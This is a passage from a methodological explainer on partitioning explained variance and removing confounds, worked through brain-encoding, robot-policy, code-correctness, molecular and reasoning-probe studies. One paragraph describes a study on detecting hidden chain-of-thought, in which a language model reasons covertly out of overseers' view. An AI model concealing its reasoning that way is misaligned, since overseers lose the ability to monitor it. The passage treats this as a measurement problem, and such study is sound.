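The semantic group is also the largest, with 41% of the features at this layer, and a large group has more chances to predict something. The researchers therefore tested the same number of randomly chosen features, which gave a correlation of 0.198. Features also differ in how much their strength varies, and the semantic ones account for 52% of the total variance in strength. A second, variance-matched baseline adds random features until they reach the same 52%, which takes about 55% of the dictionary.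 This baseline gave a correlation of 0.213, so neither the number of semantic features nor how much they vary explains their lead.

The baseline doesn't match the timing of the semantic features, which are active mainly on content words such as nouns and verbs. The semantic features might therefore fit a voxel better than the baseline does even if that voxel responded to every content word, regardless of meaning.

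### The partition at layer 24

Here a group's unique variance is the full R² minus that of a model fitted on the other four groups:

| Group | R² of the group alone | Unique variance | Share of the full R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.081 | 0.048 | 52% |
| Syntactic | 0.016 | 0.011 | 12% |
| Prediction | 0.008 | 0.006 | 7% |
| Lexical | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Other | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1% |
| Shared | | 0.026 | 28% |
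| All five groups | 0.092 | | 100% |

The zero for lexical features applies only to this layer. At layer 4, where they make up 48% of the dictionary, they reached a correlation of 0.112 and predicted brain activity better than any other group.

Subtracting the five unique parts from the full R² leaves the shared figure of 0.026 (0.092 − 0.066). The researchers suggest that this figure reflects interactions between meaning and syntax, but the subtraction cannot confirm this, because it combines every overlap between any of the groups into one number.

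With *k* groups, the explained variance has 2^*k* − 1 parts, one for every possible combination of groups. Three groups A, B and C have seven:

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Only A | R²(ABC) − R²(BC) |
| Only B | R²(ABC) − R²(AC) |
| Only C | R²(ABC) − R²(AB) |
| A and B, not C | R²(AC) + R²(BC) − R²(C) − R²(ABC) |
| A and C, not B | R²(AB) + R²(BC) − R²(B) − R²(ABC) |
| B and C, not A | R²(AB) + R²(AC) − R²(A) − R²(ABC) |
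| A, B and C | R²(A) + R²(B) + R²(C) − R²(AB) − R²(AC) − R²(BC) + R²(ABC) |

Five groups have 31 parts, of which five are unique and 26 are overlaps. The 0.026 is the sum of the 26 overlaps. Separating them would require fitting 31 models, one for each combination of groups.

### Negative shared variance

An overlap can also be negative. Suppose that R²(A) = 0.10, R²(B) = 0.05 and R²(AB) = 0.25. Then

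unique A = 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20

unique B = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15

shared = 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.10

A's unique variance is twice the variance A explains on its own, an effect called suppression. For example, a voxel might respond more strongly to emotional sentences and to long ones, in a story where emotional sentences tend to be short. Emotion alone predicts the response poorly, because the shortness of the emotional sentences cancels part of its effect. Length alone also predicts it poorly, because the long sentences tend to be less emotional. A model with both predictors can separate the two effects and predicts the response much better than either alone. If each predictor correlates positively with the response, the numbers above arise when emotion and length correlate at about −0.41.

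The shared part can be negative, so it is better understood as a difference than as an amount of variance. It is the information that the two sets duplicate minus the extra prediction they achieve only in combination. A value near zero may mean that both quantities are small or that they cancel out. Small negative values can also come from noise in held-out data.

Some of the overlaps at layer 24 are negative. The separate R² values of the four non-semantic groups add up to 0.027, which is the most these groups could explain together if they only duplicated each other's information. But removing the semantic features from the full model leaves an R² of 0.092 − 0.048 = 0.044. The semantic features' overlap with the other groups is 0.081 − 0.048 = 0.033. This exceeds the total overlap of 0.026, so the overlaps among the other four groups must add up to −0.007. The "28% shared" is therefore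 not the share of variance that several groups can each explain.

Several other figures in the study don't fit together:

- The R² values in the table are the squares of the average correlations. A model fitted only on non-semantic features had a correlation of 0.189, which gives an R² of 0.036 and would put the semantic features' unique variance at 0.056.
- The researchers also calculated Shapley values, which average a group's contribution over every order in which the groups could enter the model. These should add up to the full R² of 0.092 but add up to 0.083.
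- Replacing the semantic features with their average values reportedly lowered the squared correlation by 0.14, which is more than the full model had to lose.

Semantic features come first by a wide margin in all of these calculations, so the ranking is more credible than the percentages.

### Position and word rate in the cortical study

The study describes no predictors for position or word rate in its brain models. The researchers filtered out slow changes in the fMRI signal, which probably removes some of the drift over a story but not the effect of fast or slow speech. In a separate analysis of reading times, they controlled for a word's position in the sentence, its length and its frequency, and semantic features still improved the predictions.

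The features in the brain models could easily reflect word rate. The researchers spread each word's feature strengths over the following seconds to imitate the slow blood-oxygen response, so the contributions of neighbouring words add up. A feature that responds to many content words will therefore tend to be stronger when the speaker talks fast.

Word rate probably doesn't explain why semantic features beat the random baseline, since a random half of the dictionary should encode word rate about as well. The lexical group is further evidence that word rate matters little here. It has about 1,800 features at layer 24, some of which should also be stronger in fast speech, yet it predicts almost nothing. Word rate could still account for some of the 0.285 that the semantic features reach. The seven-part partition would show how much, with semantic features as A, all other features as B, and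 position and word rate as C.

The regional result is harder to explain by word rate, because word rate should affect all kinds of semantic features. The researchers divided these features into five kinds and the brain's language network into five regions. They used three earlier lines of brain research to predict which 10 of the 25 pairings would be strongest. Seven pairings were significant, and six of them were among the 10 predicted (*p* = 0.007), although the text then lists eight. For example, features for concrete things predicted activity in the posterior temporal cortex, and features for emotion predicted activity in the anterior temporal cortex.

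The researchers scored each kind of feature separately and did not partition the variance between them. Stories often describe emotions and social situations together, so a region that responds to only one could appear to respond to both.

### Ratings of meaning as the second set

Another way to measure the role of meaning is to describe the words without using the network's activations. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four language models rate each content word on 65 properties, such as how visible, painful or social the thing it refers to is. The models rated each word in a ten-token context, so "knife" can score higher on harm in a sentence about an injury than in one about cooking. When compared with ratings from 921 people, the average of the models' ratings reached 75% to 81% of the highest correlation that noise in the human ratings allowed.

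Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, then divided the explained variance in brain responses between these ratings and the activations of the language model LLaMA2-7B. They used seven people's recordings from the same public collection as the SAE study. LLaMA2-7B alone explained 0.039 of the variance and the ratings alone explained 0.028. Of this variance, 0.028 was shared, 0.011 was unique to LLaMA2-7B, and 0.0007 was unique to the ratings. The ratings could account for 71% of what LLaMA2-7B explained. This is the same measure as Ω, but with meaning in place of the confounds. Some of the remaining 29% may come from context, since LLaMA2-7B received at least 256 preceding words.

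Kolling and Toneva tested each part with a block permutation test. They shuffled the data in blocks so that the predictions no longer lined up with the responses, recalculated the partition, and repeated this 1,000 times. A part is significant if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. Because brain responses are autocorrelated, an unrelated prediction can match them by chance for many seconds in a row. Shuffling intact blocks allows such long matches to occur in the shuffled data too, whereas shuffling individual measurements would break them up and make the test too easy to pass.

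All three parts were significant in every region, and the ratings' unique part was positive in all seven people. However, the shuffling breaks the link between the brain and both sets of predictors, so the results are compared with a case where neither set predicts anything. A stricter test of the 0.0007 would shuffle only the ratings and leave LLaMA2-7B's predictions in place.

The test also cannot distinguish meaning from word rate. Kolling and Toneva added up the ratings of all the words in each two-second measurement, so the totals rise with the number of content words. The average correlation between two properties was 0.08 across individual words but 0.22 across measurements, and it fell to 0.07 after they removed the effect of the number of content words. They made this correction only for these correlations, not for the partition, so some of the shared 0.028 may be due to word rate.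 In the original SCRIBE study, Kolling and colleagues controlled for syntax using parts of speech and two measures of sentence structure, and the ratings still explained unique variance. They list low-level properties and word statistics among the controls still to be tested.

The 65 properties also show how unique variance can understate the importance of correlated predictors. When Kolling and Toneva removed one property at a time, the shared part never fell by more than about 3%, because other properties carried much of the same information. The separate losses for the twenty properties with the largest effects add up to 17%, but removing all twenty at once reduced the shared part by 27%.

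### Orthogonalising both sides

Researchers can also calculate unique variance by residualising, or orthogonalising, both the activations and the target variable against the confounds. In the earlier example, with R²(B) = 0.25 and R²(AB) = 0.40, the confounds leave 0.75 of the variance unexplained. The activations uniquely explain 0.15, a fifth of that remainder, so the R² for the residuals is 0.20. Multiplying this by 0.75 makes it comparable with the unique variance from an ordinary partition.

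With ordinary regression, the two methods give identical answers on the data used for fitting. They can differ with ridge penalties and held-out data, so running both helps check whether the result depends on how the penalties affected the joint model. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reports such a check, using the brain responses of three people who looked at pictures of 720 kinds of objects. The researchers partitioned the responses between LLaMA3-70B's representations of the objects and alternatives such as dimensions derived from 4.1 million human similarity judgments. Orthogonalising gave qualitatively similar results.

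### Scene and target in a robot policy

A partition can also be reversed, with labels as the predictors and the strength of a learned feature as the outcome. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a partition of this kind to study robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with the same task, so a policy can succeed by recognising the scene without following the instruction.

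To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another reachable object. In simulation, the policy π0.5 still reached for the original object in 86.5% of trials and for the requested one in 13%. Linear probes could still identify the requested object almost perfectly from the activations of the instruction's tokens.

The researchers then examined how these activations were organised before and after fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a general model to particular robot tasks. They collected activations for 60 simulated combinations of scene and target, from ten scenes with six objects each, and for 36 real ones. They stacked the activations from the two versions of the model and factorised them together:

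*X*_before ≈ *A*_before *B*ᵀ and *X*_after ≈ *A*_after *B*ᵀ, with no negative values in either *A*

Each column of *B* is a direction in activation space, called a component. Each row of *A* gives the strengths of the components for one combination of scene and target. This method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) because only the strengths have to be nonnegative, while the directions can contain negative numbers. Like an SAE, it uses no labels. Because both versions share the same *B*, the researchers could follow each component through fine-tuning.

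For every component, they predicted its strength from the scene label, from the target label and from both, and calculated each label's unique variance.

If every scene contained the same six objects, the scene and target labels would be independent and the shared part would be zero. When scenes contain different objects, knowing the scene narrows the possible targets, and the unique parts leave out whatever either label could explain. The joint model adds the effects of scene and target, so it misses a component that responds only to one object in one scene.

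After fine-tuning, at every layer analysed from the second onward, the scene uniquely explained more variance in all 12 components, and the target uniquely explained less. In both the simulated and the real scenes, the components went from mostly tracking the target to mostly tracking the scene.

The target's share of the variance can fall without the network losing information about the target. Suppose a component's variance before fine-tuning consists of 6 units from the target, 2 from the scene and 2 from neither, so the target explains 60%. If fine-tuning adds 20 units of scene variance and changes nothing else, the target explains only 20%, although the component distinguishes the targets as well as before. This is consistent with the probes, which identified the target almost perfectly before and after fine-tuning.

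The partition also doesn't show that the change causes the robot's errors, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it does. The partition describes the activations of the instruction's tokens, but a separate part of the network generates the movements. By an attention-based measure, the instruction contributed only 26% to 28% of that part's input in π0.5's main simulated tests, and about 10% on the real robot.

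## Predicting whether code will run correctly: removing prompt length

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, June 2026) tests whether a probe can predict, before a language model writes anything, whether its code will be correct. Prompt length was a suspected confound. The brain and robot studies divided explained variance between sets of predictors, but Di Cicco removed prompt length from the activations. The probe still worked well, so prompt length doesn't explain the result, but other signs of a task's difficulty might.

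### Model, tasks and probe

The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model with 36 layers and activations of 2,560 numbers. It attempted 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that runs the code against tests. The tasks came from three difficulty levels, and the model passed 178 tasks (40%) on its first attempt.

For each task, Di Cicco recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. At that point the model has processed the whole task but generated none of its answer, so the probe cannot rely on mistakes in the finished code.

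The probe was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Before fitting it, Di Cicco rescaled the 2,560 entries and reduced them to the directions that account for 95% of their variance. Each of the 50 runs used a random 80% of the tasks for training and the remaining 20%, about 89 tasks, for testing.

Di Cicco recorded layers 29 to 36 and chose the layer and the penalty by nested cross-validation, which compares the options on further splits of the training tasks. Choosing the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result. The choice of layer mattered little, since the average AUC differed by only 0.005 between layers.

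| Predictors | Type of model | Average test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Logistic regression | 0.881 |
| Activations with prompt length removed | Logistic regression | 0.842 |
| Prompt length only | Logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Prompt length only | Small neural network | 0.657 |
| Prompt length only | Gradient boosting | 0.649 |
| Prompt length only | Random forest | 0.642 |

The reported 95% intervals are narrow (±0.008 for the first row), but they describe the variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new sample of 444 tasks, a standard approximation gives about ±0.035.

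### What the result excludes

The baselines in the last four rows are strong evidence against prompt length as the full explanation. A probe that used only length could not outperform the best possible length-based predictor, however the activations encode length. The three non-linear models could have found a curved relation, such as medium-length prompts being the hardest, but none did better than logistic regression.

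Di Cicco subtracted only the linear effect of length, so a nonlinear effect could remain in the residuals. Judging by the same baselines, that effect alone could raise the probe's AUC to only about 0.66, far below the observed 0.842.

Removing prompt length lowers the AUC from 0.881 to 0.842, but this drop doesn't measure length's share of the result, because AUCs don't add up the way parts of R² do. The activations score 0.381 above the chance level of 0.5, the residualised activations 0.342 and length alone 0.157. The last two sum to 0.499, well above the 0.381 for the original activations.

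Di Cicco describes what remains after residualising as "genuinely the representation's own". That would follow only if length were the only confound. Length is one proxy for difficulty, and the study did not control for the others:

- The tasks have difficulty labels. A probe that only distinguished easy tasks from hard ones would already predict many of the passes.
- The model may be good at some topics, such as string handling, and bad at others, such as graph algorithms. The topic is easy to detect from the prompt.
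- LiveCodeBench collects its problems from several contest websites, which differ in format and difficulty. A probe could partly succeed by detecting the website.
- Di Cicco limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens. A solution that needed more was cut off and would normally fail, so the probe may partly predict the length of the answer, which prompt length measures poorly.

Whether these are confounds depends on the claim. The title claims only that correctness can be decoded before generation, and the data support this for one model and one benchmark. Showing that the model represents its own chance of success would require comparing the probe with other ways of judging the task. If an unrelated model's activations predicted Qwen's passes equally well, the probe would probably be detecting general difficulty.

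### Residualising inside cross-validation

A probe's score is meaningful only if the test tasks had no influence on it, and this applies to the removal of the confound as well. In each of the 50 runs, Di Cicco therefore fitted the regression on length again:

1. Split the tasks into a training set and a test set.
2. For each of the 2,560 entries, fit a straight line that predicts the entry from the number of prompt tokens, using only the training tasks.
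3. Subtract the line's predictions from the training activations.
4. Subtract the predictions of the same line from the test activations, without fitting it again.
5. Fit the probe on the training residuals and score it on the test residuals.

Suppose a line fitted only to the training tasks predicts one entry as 0.2 + 0.001 × tokens. For a test task with 600 tokens, the predicted value is 0.8. If the actual value is 1.1, the residual is 0.3.

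Fitting the line once on all the tasks biases the score downwards, even though the line is never fitted to the labels. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) showed this in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. They predicted the sex of 217 people from brain scans and treated brain size as the confound. When they regressed brain size out of the scans using the full dataset, the accuracy in some analyses was significantly worse than guessing. Fitting the regression within each fold (each split into training and test data) removed the bias.

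Scores can fall below chance because residuals from a fit on all the data have exactly zero correlation with the confound across the whole dataset. If the correlation is slightly positive in the training part, it has to be negative in the test part. When the confound is closely related to the label, the residuals' correlation with the label tends to reverse in the same way, so the probe learns a rule from the training data that is wrong in the test data.

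In Di Cicco's study, the bias would probably have been small, because prompt length is only moderately related to whether the code passes. The bias is more serious when the confound nearly determines the label.

As an alternative to regression, Snoek and colleagues also tried dropping participants until brain size no longer correlated with sex, as a researcher might drop tasks until passed and failed prompts had similar lengths. Dropping participants biased the accuracy upwards because it tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify.

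The same rule applies when researchers residualise the target. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* predicts traits such as fluid intelligence from brain connectivity. The researchers fitted the regression of the target on the confounds using the training participants, then applied its weights to the other participants. They also included the square of age and the product of age and sex as confounds, to remove some nonlinear effects.

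### Information that residualising adds

Fitting within folds does not prevent a second problem, in which subtraction adds information about the confound to the predictors. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, give the problem its name. It is easiest to see with a feature that can only be 0 or 1 and a confound that splits the cases into two groups. Residualising then means subtracting each group's average. Suppose the feature averages 0.50 in group A and 0.52 in group B:

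| Group | Original value | Group average | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| B | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The original values are almost useless for guessing a case's group. After the subtraction, each residual occurs in only one group, so a decision tree, which sorts cases by whether they lie above or below certain thresholds, can identify the group every time. Linear regression on this feature cannot, because the average residual is zero in both groups.

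Leakage can also occur with continuous features if their distributions are skewed or their values are rounded. Hamdan and colleagues simulated confounds of different strengths in ten standard datasets and found signs of leakage in five, even though they fitted every regression within folds.

Their medical example shows how misleading the effect can be. They predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 126 people from 6,016 speech features, using a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after they removed age, sex, education and depression scores. Removing only the depression score raised it to 0.91.

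A rise in AUC can be genuine if the confound was hiding a real signal. To check this, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled every speech feature between participants before residualising. The shuffled features contained no information about who had ADHD, yet the AUC after removing depression was 0.84. That information could only have come from the depression score, which correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61.

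They recommend comparing scores with and without the removal and investigating any rise. They know of no test that can completely rule out leakage. Di Cicco's AUC fell after the removal, and the probe was linear, so leakage is unlikely to explain the 0.842.

### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

In ordinary least-squares regression, residualising a feature against the confounds gives it the same coefficient as including the confounds as extra predictors. Residualising the target too doesn't change that coefficient. This is the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, named after papers from 1933 and 1963, although *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that statisticians already knew equivalent forms.

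Take a regression with one feature *a* and a set of confounds *B*, which includes a constant:

*y* = *Bβ* + *aθ* + *e*

Let *ã* be the residual of *a* after regression on *B*. Least squares guarantees that the sum of products of *ã* with each confound is zero, and so is its sum of products with the error *e*. Multiplying both sides by *ã* and adding up over all cases leaves

Σ*ãy* = *θ*Σ*ãa* = *θ*Σ*ã*², so *θ* = Σ*ãy* / Σ*ã*²

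The full regression's coefficient *θ* is therefore the slope from a regression of *y* on *ã* alone. Residualising *y* as well doesn't change this slope, because it only subtracts a combination of the confounds from *y*, and each confound's products with *ã* sum to zero. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that residualising the predictor is crucial but residualising the outcome is not.

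The five programming tasks used earlier to illustrate residualising show the difference, with new values for the minutes. Length again predicts 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 for both variables:

| Feature strength | Feature residual | Minutes | Minutes residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 7 | −2 |
| 10 | −2 | 9 | −3 |
| 16 | 1 | 18 | 3 |

The slope is 10/10 = 1 when the researcher regresses either the minutes or the minutes residual on the feature residual. But if the researcher residualises only the minutes and keeps the original feature strengths, the slope is 10/100 = 0.1, because most of the feature's variation still comes from length.

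The slope is the same for both targets, but R² is not. The squared deviations of the minutes from their average add up to 114, and those of the minutes residual to 24. The feature residual accounts for 10 in both cases. It therefore explains 10/114, or 9%, of the original variance, which is the unique variance from the two-set partition. It explains 10/24, or 42%, of the variance that length leaves over. The second figure is called the partial R²:

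partial R² = (R²(AB) − R²(B)) / (1 − R²(B))

According to *The Frisch--Waugh--Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020), the theorem is a fact of linear algebra and needs no assumptions about how the data arose, so it cannot show whether *B* contains the right confounds. The usual standard errors need a correction, because software that receives only the residuals doesn't count the coefficients used to produce them. In the five-task example, the software would report half the correct variance for the slope. With hundreds of tasks and one confound, the difference is negligible.

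The theorem does not apply exactly to Di Cicco's probe, a penalised logistic regression scored on held-out tasks, so adding length as a predictor could have given a somewhat different result from subtracting it.

### Composition and structure in molecular models

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, March 2026) shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. The study examines ten networks that predict properties of molecules. These properties depend on composition (which atoms a molecule contains) and structure (how the atoms are arranged). The study measures how much a linear probe can predict from the activations after composition is removed.

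Steier described the composition of each of 2,000 small molecules from the QM9 dataset by its shares of five elements and its number of atoms. The main target was the HOMO-LUMO gap, an energy difference between two electron states of a molecule. Composition alone explained 38.9% of the gap's variance.

If only the activations are residualised, the probe is scored against all the variance in the gap. Since it should no longer be able to predict the part due to composition, its R² can reach at most about 1 − 0.389 = 0.611. If the gap is residualised too, the maximum is 1. Steier reported both versions for six networks, and dividing the first by 0.611 shows how much of the increase comes from the denominator:

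| Network | R², only activations residualised | The same, divided by 0.611 | Partial R², both residualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSNet | 0.444 | 0.727 | 0.826 |
| ANI-2x | 0.276 | 0.452 | 0.691 |
| MACE, pretrained on millions of structures | 0.295 | 0.483 | 0.644 |
| SchNet | 0.238 | 0.390 | 0.538 |
| DimeNet++ | 0.176 | 0.288 | 0.440 |
| MACE, trained on QM9 | 0.090 | 0.147 | 0.167 |

ViSNet's score rises from 0.444 to 0.826 without any change in the network. The new denominator explains most of this increase, and the rest may come from how the probe is fitted. When composition stays in the target, the residualised activations cannot predict it, so it acts as noise and makes the probe's weights less accurate.

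The ranking changes less than the scores do. ViSNet ranks first and the MACE network trained on QM9 ranks last by both measures. Only ANI-2x and the pretrained MACE swap places.

Steier calculated the scores in this table after removing composition from all 2,000 molecules at once. Removing it within folds instead raised the pretrained MACE's score from 0.295 to 0.364 and the QM9 version's from 0.090 to 0.101, consistent with the downward bias that Snoek and colleagues found. The size of the change for ViSNet is unclear because Steier reports its within-fold score as 0.513 in the main results but 0.467 in several robustness checks.

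An earlier version of the study residualised the gap but not the activations, which the theorem shows to be a mistake, and reported 0.783 for the pretrained MACE. Residualising the activations instead gave 0.292. According to Steier, the first score was higher because the probe could still use composition. If the 0.783 was measured against the residualised gap, the smaller denominator would also have raised it.

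Steier also tested whether the residuals still contained information about composition. The average mass of a molecule's atoms depends only on the proportions of its elements, so a probe should not be able to predict it from the residuals if that information is gone. Ridge regression had an R² of about zero for all six networks tested, but gradient-boosted trees, a non-linear method, reached between 0.68 and 0.95.

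The study's explanation is that the activations also encode nonlinear functions of composition, which a linear regression does not remove. Subtraction may also have added information, as in the ADHD example. Shuffling the activations between molecules before residualising would help distinguish these explanations.

Steier recommends linear probes for residualised activations because of this result, but uses a non-linear probe to conclude that ANI-2x encodes rich structural information in a non-linear form. That probe, a small neural network, predicted the gap from ANI-2x's residuals with an R² of 0.784, against 0.331 for the linear probe. Some of the improvement could equally come from composition, since a non-linear method had recovered composition from ANI-2x's residuals.

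Comparing isomers avoids the problem. Isomers are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, so no function of composition, linear or not, can distinguish them. Steier formed 38,784 pairs of isomers and trained a classifier to predict which molecule in each pair had the larger gap. The classifier was right for 88.1% of pairs using ViSNet's residuals and 66.5% using residuals from the MACE network trained on QM9. Using the composition part of the activations, it was right for 52.5%, close to chance.

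These percentages may be somewhat too high. Each molecule appears in about 40 pairs, so unless all of its pairs stay in the same fold, the classifier can partly learn which individual molecules have large gaps. For the programming tasks, a similar test would compare passed and failed tasks whose prompts have the same number of tokens.

### Adding activations to a baseline

A researcher can also leave the activations unchanged and give the confounds to the probe as additional predictors. Snoek and colleagues warn that this is not enough, because the joint model's accuracy doesn't show which predictors produced it. Researchers have to compare the joint model with a baseline model.

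Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this comparison for language models in *Conditional probing*. Researchers had often trained one probe on a baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context, and another on the activations, then compared their accuracies. But two equally accurate probes may be right about different words, so equal accuracies don't show that the activations add nothing to the baseline.

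Conditional probing measures what the activations add to the baseline:

gain = loss(*B*) − loss(*B* and *A*)

Here *B* is the baseline, *A* is the activations, and the loss is the average prediction error of the best probe of a chosen type. Hewitt and colleagues call the gain usable information because it depends on what that type of probe can extract. With word vectors as the baseline, they found that properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested. A deep layer can lose some information about a word's identity, which often determines its part of speech, while still adding information from the context.

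Like unique variance, the gain excludes everything the baseline can already predict. It is safer than residualising when probes are non-linear. If the baseline probe can fit curved functions of the confound, the activations don't add to the gain by encoding those functions, and because nothing is subtracted, there is no leakage like that described by Hamdan and colleagues. However, a single penalty may shrink the weight on the token count too much, a problem that banded ridge regression solves for brain data.

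Di Cicco reports the AUC for the activations alone and for length alone, but not for the two together. A well-fitted joint model should do at least as well as the activations alone, so adding the activations to length should raise the AUC from 0.657 for length alone to at least 0.881. Adding difficulty level, topic and contest website to the baseline would probably reduce this gain, but the result would be more informative than either published comparison.

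### Confidence scores and indicators of hidden reasoning

The length of the answer raises similar questions. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether a model's confidence in the first token of an answer predicts that the answer is correct. They took the 100 most likely first tokens, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated

confidence = 1 − *H* / log 100

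where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. For three models and two sets of factual questions, it predicted correctness with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.90.

Wrong answers tend to be longer, so Gabriel and Wang checked whether the confidence score only tracked length. They correlated confidence with answer length, then removed the effect of correctness from both and correlated the residuals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on the question set PopQA, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA. Correctness therefore doesn't fully explain the correlation between confidence and length on TriviaQA.

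This check does not show whether confidence predicts correctness beyond length, because Gabriel and Wang did not remove length from both confidence and correctness. Still, their figures suggest that length plays only a small part. Its correlation with confidence was never stronger than −0.25, so in a linear model, length could produce a correlation of at most 0.25 between confidence and correctness, even if length predicted correctness perfectly. The AUCs suggest a stronger relation.

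Removing length changed the conclusion in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two versions of Qwen3-4B the same questions with three prompts: one asking for step-by-step reasoning, one asking for a direct answer, and one neutral. They measured six indicators, including the entropy of the model's token predictions and how often it gave the same answer to a reworded question. Their score is positive if the indicators under the neutral prompt are closer to those for step-by-step reasoning than to those for direct answers.

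On 50 school mathematics problems, the main analysis gave scores of 2.37 and 1.77. But many control sets of single-step sums and factual questions, which should need no hidden reasoning, also scored high. Singh and colleagues then residualised each indicator on the logarithm of the output length, which the unadjusted score had largely been measuring. The scores for the mathematics problems fell only to 1.87 and 1.41, while those for the control questions fell close to zero and were not significantly positive in seven of eight cases.

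The adjusted score is harder to interpret than this contrast suggests. Singh and colleagues fitted one regression across all three prompts. They forced the reasoning-tuned version of the model to answer directly by closing its reasoning block in advance, and half of these answers to the mathematics problems had six tokens or fewer. Length therefore nearly separates direct answers from step-by-step ones, so removing it also removes much of the difference that the score is meant to use. They acknowledge that the adjustment may remove variation caused by reasoning itself, which would happen if the model reasons by writing more.

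## Types of reasoning: when the label and the data source coincide

Removing prompt length was informative in Di Cicco's study because tasks with equally long prompts could still pass or fail. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probed a language model for three types of reasoning but took each type from a different benchmark, so tasks from the same source never differed in type. When they removed the source, the probe's accuracy fell from 100% to chance, and they concluded that the probe had detected only the format of the tasks. They were right to distrust the 100%, but accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the model represents, because the source and the type of reasoning were the same variable.

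### The perfect probe

Deduction applies rules to reach a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Induction generalises from observed cases, and abduction looks for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Sahoo and colleagues took 250 tasks of each type:

| Benchmark | Assigned type | Task | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Logic questions about a short passage | 4 | 73.2% |
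| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | Science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Abductive | Choose the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

The model was Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers. All tasks used the same prompt template, which asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers turned off the model's thinking mode because its text might differ in style between the reasoning types. They trained a logistic regression to predict the reasoning type from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

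Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. Accuracy should start low for any property of the text, because every prompt ends with the same words and the last token's vector contains nothing about the task until the network adds information from earlier tokens. At layer 32 the three types formed separate clusters. The clusters also differed in intrinsic dimensionality (20.6, 28.5 and 33.6), an estimate of how many directions the points in a cluster vary in.

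The three benchmarks differ in topic, vocabulary and layout as well as in type of reasoning. A baseline model that only counted words could probably tell them apart almost perfectly, although Sahoo and colleagues did not test one. Results like these therefore may not show that a model represents each type of reasoning separately, though researchers often take them as evidence that it does.

The study argues that the probe follows the benchmark. Some ARC questions, for example, may require deduction, and a probe that detected deduction should label those questions deductive, but this one labeled every ARC question inductive. The argument is reasonable, but it needs independent labels for the individual questions, which the study doesn't have. It also applies only to this probe, since the model could still represent the type of reasoning in directions that the probe did not need.

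### The four checks

Sahoo and colleagues tested for a format confound in four stages:

1. They trained a second probe to predict the benchmark, which also reached 100%.
2. They trained a classifier on the number of answer options alone and reported an accuracy of 33.3%.
3. They repeated the main analysis on the four-option tasks only, and the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly.
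4. They residualised the activations on the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy on the residuals was about 33.5%, and chance was 33.3%.

The result of the first check was guaranteed, because replacing "deductive" with "LogiQA" in every label only renames the classes. Comparing the two accuracies is useful only when some benchmarks contain several reasoning types or some reasoning types come from several benchmarks.

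The 33.3% accuracy reported for the second check appears to be wrong. All 250 two-option tasks come from αNLI, so a classifier given only the number of options can label all of them correctly. The 500 four-option tasks are split evenly between LogiQA and ARC, so giving them all the same label is right 250 times. The accuracy should therefore be 500/750, or about 67%. A classifier that gives every task the same label would score 33.3%, so the option counts may not have reached the classifier correctly. The correct figure would have supported the researchers' case better, since it would show that the number of options, which has nothing to do with reasoning, is enough to predict two thirds of the labels.

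The third check shows that the probe can use differences other than the number of options. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the remaining separation to vocabulary, syntax and subject, but the type of reasoning would explain it equally well.

### Perfect collinearity

Two sets of predictors are perfectly collinear if each can be calculated exactly from the other. Suppose an entry of the activation is 5 units higher for LogiQA tasks. A regression that includes both the benchmark and the reasoning type could assign all 5 units to LogiQA, all 5 to deduction, or 2 to one and 3 to the other, and its predictions would be the same in every case.

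The two-set partition gives the same answer. Reasoning type alone, benchmark alone, and both together all give the same R², so each variable's unique part is zero. All the variance they explain is shared, and the formula assigns it to neither.

Residualising on the benchmark does credit it to the benchmark. As with any confound that splits the cases into groups, it subtracts each group's average. For one entry of the activation, with made-up values:

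| Benchmark | Type | Activation | Benchmark average | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | Deductive | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| LogiQA | Deductive | 9 | 8 | 1 |
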